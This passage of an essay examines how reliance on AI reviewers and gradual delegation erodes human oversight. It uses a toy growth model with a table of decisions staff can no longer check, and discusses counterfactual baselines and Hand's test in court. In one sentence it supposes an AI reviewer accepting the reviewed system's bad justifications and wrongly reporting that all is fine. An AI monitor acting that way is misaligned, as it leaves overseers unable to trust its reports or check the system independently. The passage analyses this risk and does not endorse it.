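All of these are probably improvements. Nobody could read 481 million transcripts, and a search by Claude is better than no search. People know more about what their systems are doing than they would without AI reviewers, but they also depend more on AI to tell them. If the reviewer accepts the same bad justifications as the system under review, it may report that everything is fine, and people will have fewer independent ways to check.

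This dependence could also feed on itself. Suppose an organisation makes 100 important decisions a day, and its staff can't check 10 of them. Each decision they can't check costs them some practice, so the number grows by 10% a year. After *t* years it is

*U*(*t*) = 10 × 1.1ᵗ,

until it reaches 100. The growth rate is invented, and real organisations could retrain their staff or hire more of them, but the pattern is informative.

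| Years from the start | Decisions staff can't check | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 26 | 2 |
| 20 | 67 | 6 |
| 25 | 100 | 2 |

In the first year, staff lose the ability to check one decision. An auditor whose count is accurate to within three decisions wouldn't be able to detect this. By the time the annual loss is large enough to worry anyone, the organisation may have lost most of the people who could reverse it. (The last increase is small only because there is nothing left to lose.)

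People may also have good reasons not to look. If the AI system makes better decisions than the staff did, complaints and costs may fall. The managers who approved each step can point to real benefits, and may be right that their own step did little harm.

The baselines differ more in this case than in the July incidents. After 20 years, staff can check 57 fewer decisions than at the start, but only 6 fewer than the year before. The default counterfactual needs an event to remove, and removing any one year's delegation might change little if the next year's managers would have made the same choice. The feasible counterfactual depends heavily on when people could have started to act. Retraining a few staff might have been enough in the second year, but by the twentieth the organisation might have to rebuild a profession.

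A court would also have difficulty with such a case. California can name a company, a victim and the days of the break-in, but someone suing over 20 years of gradual delegation would have to show which decision was careless. Each decision may have passed Hand's test at the time. The harm each manager could foresee was fairly small, rising from one lost check a day in the first year to six in the twentieth, and the saving may have been worth more.
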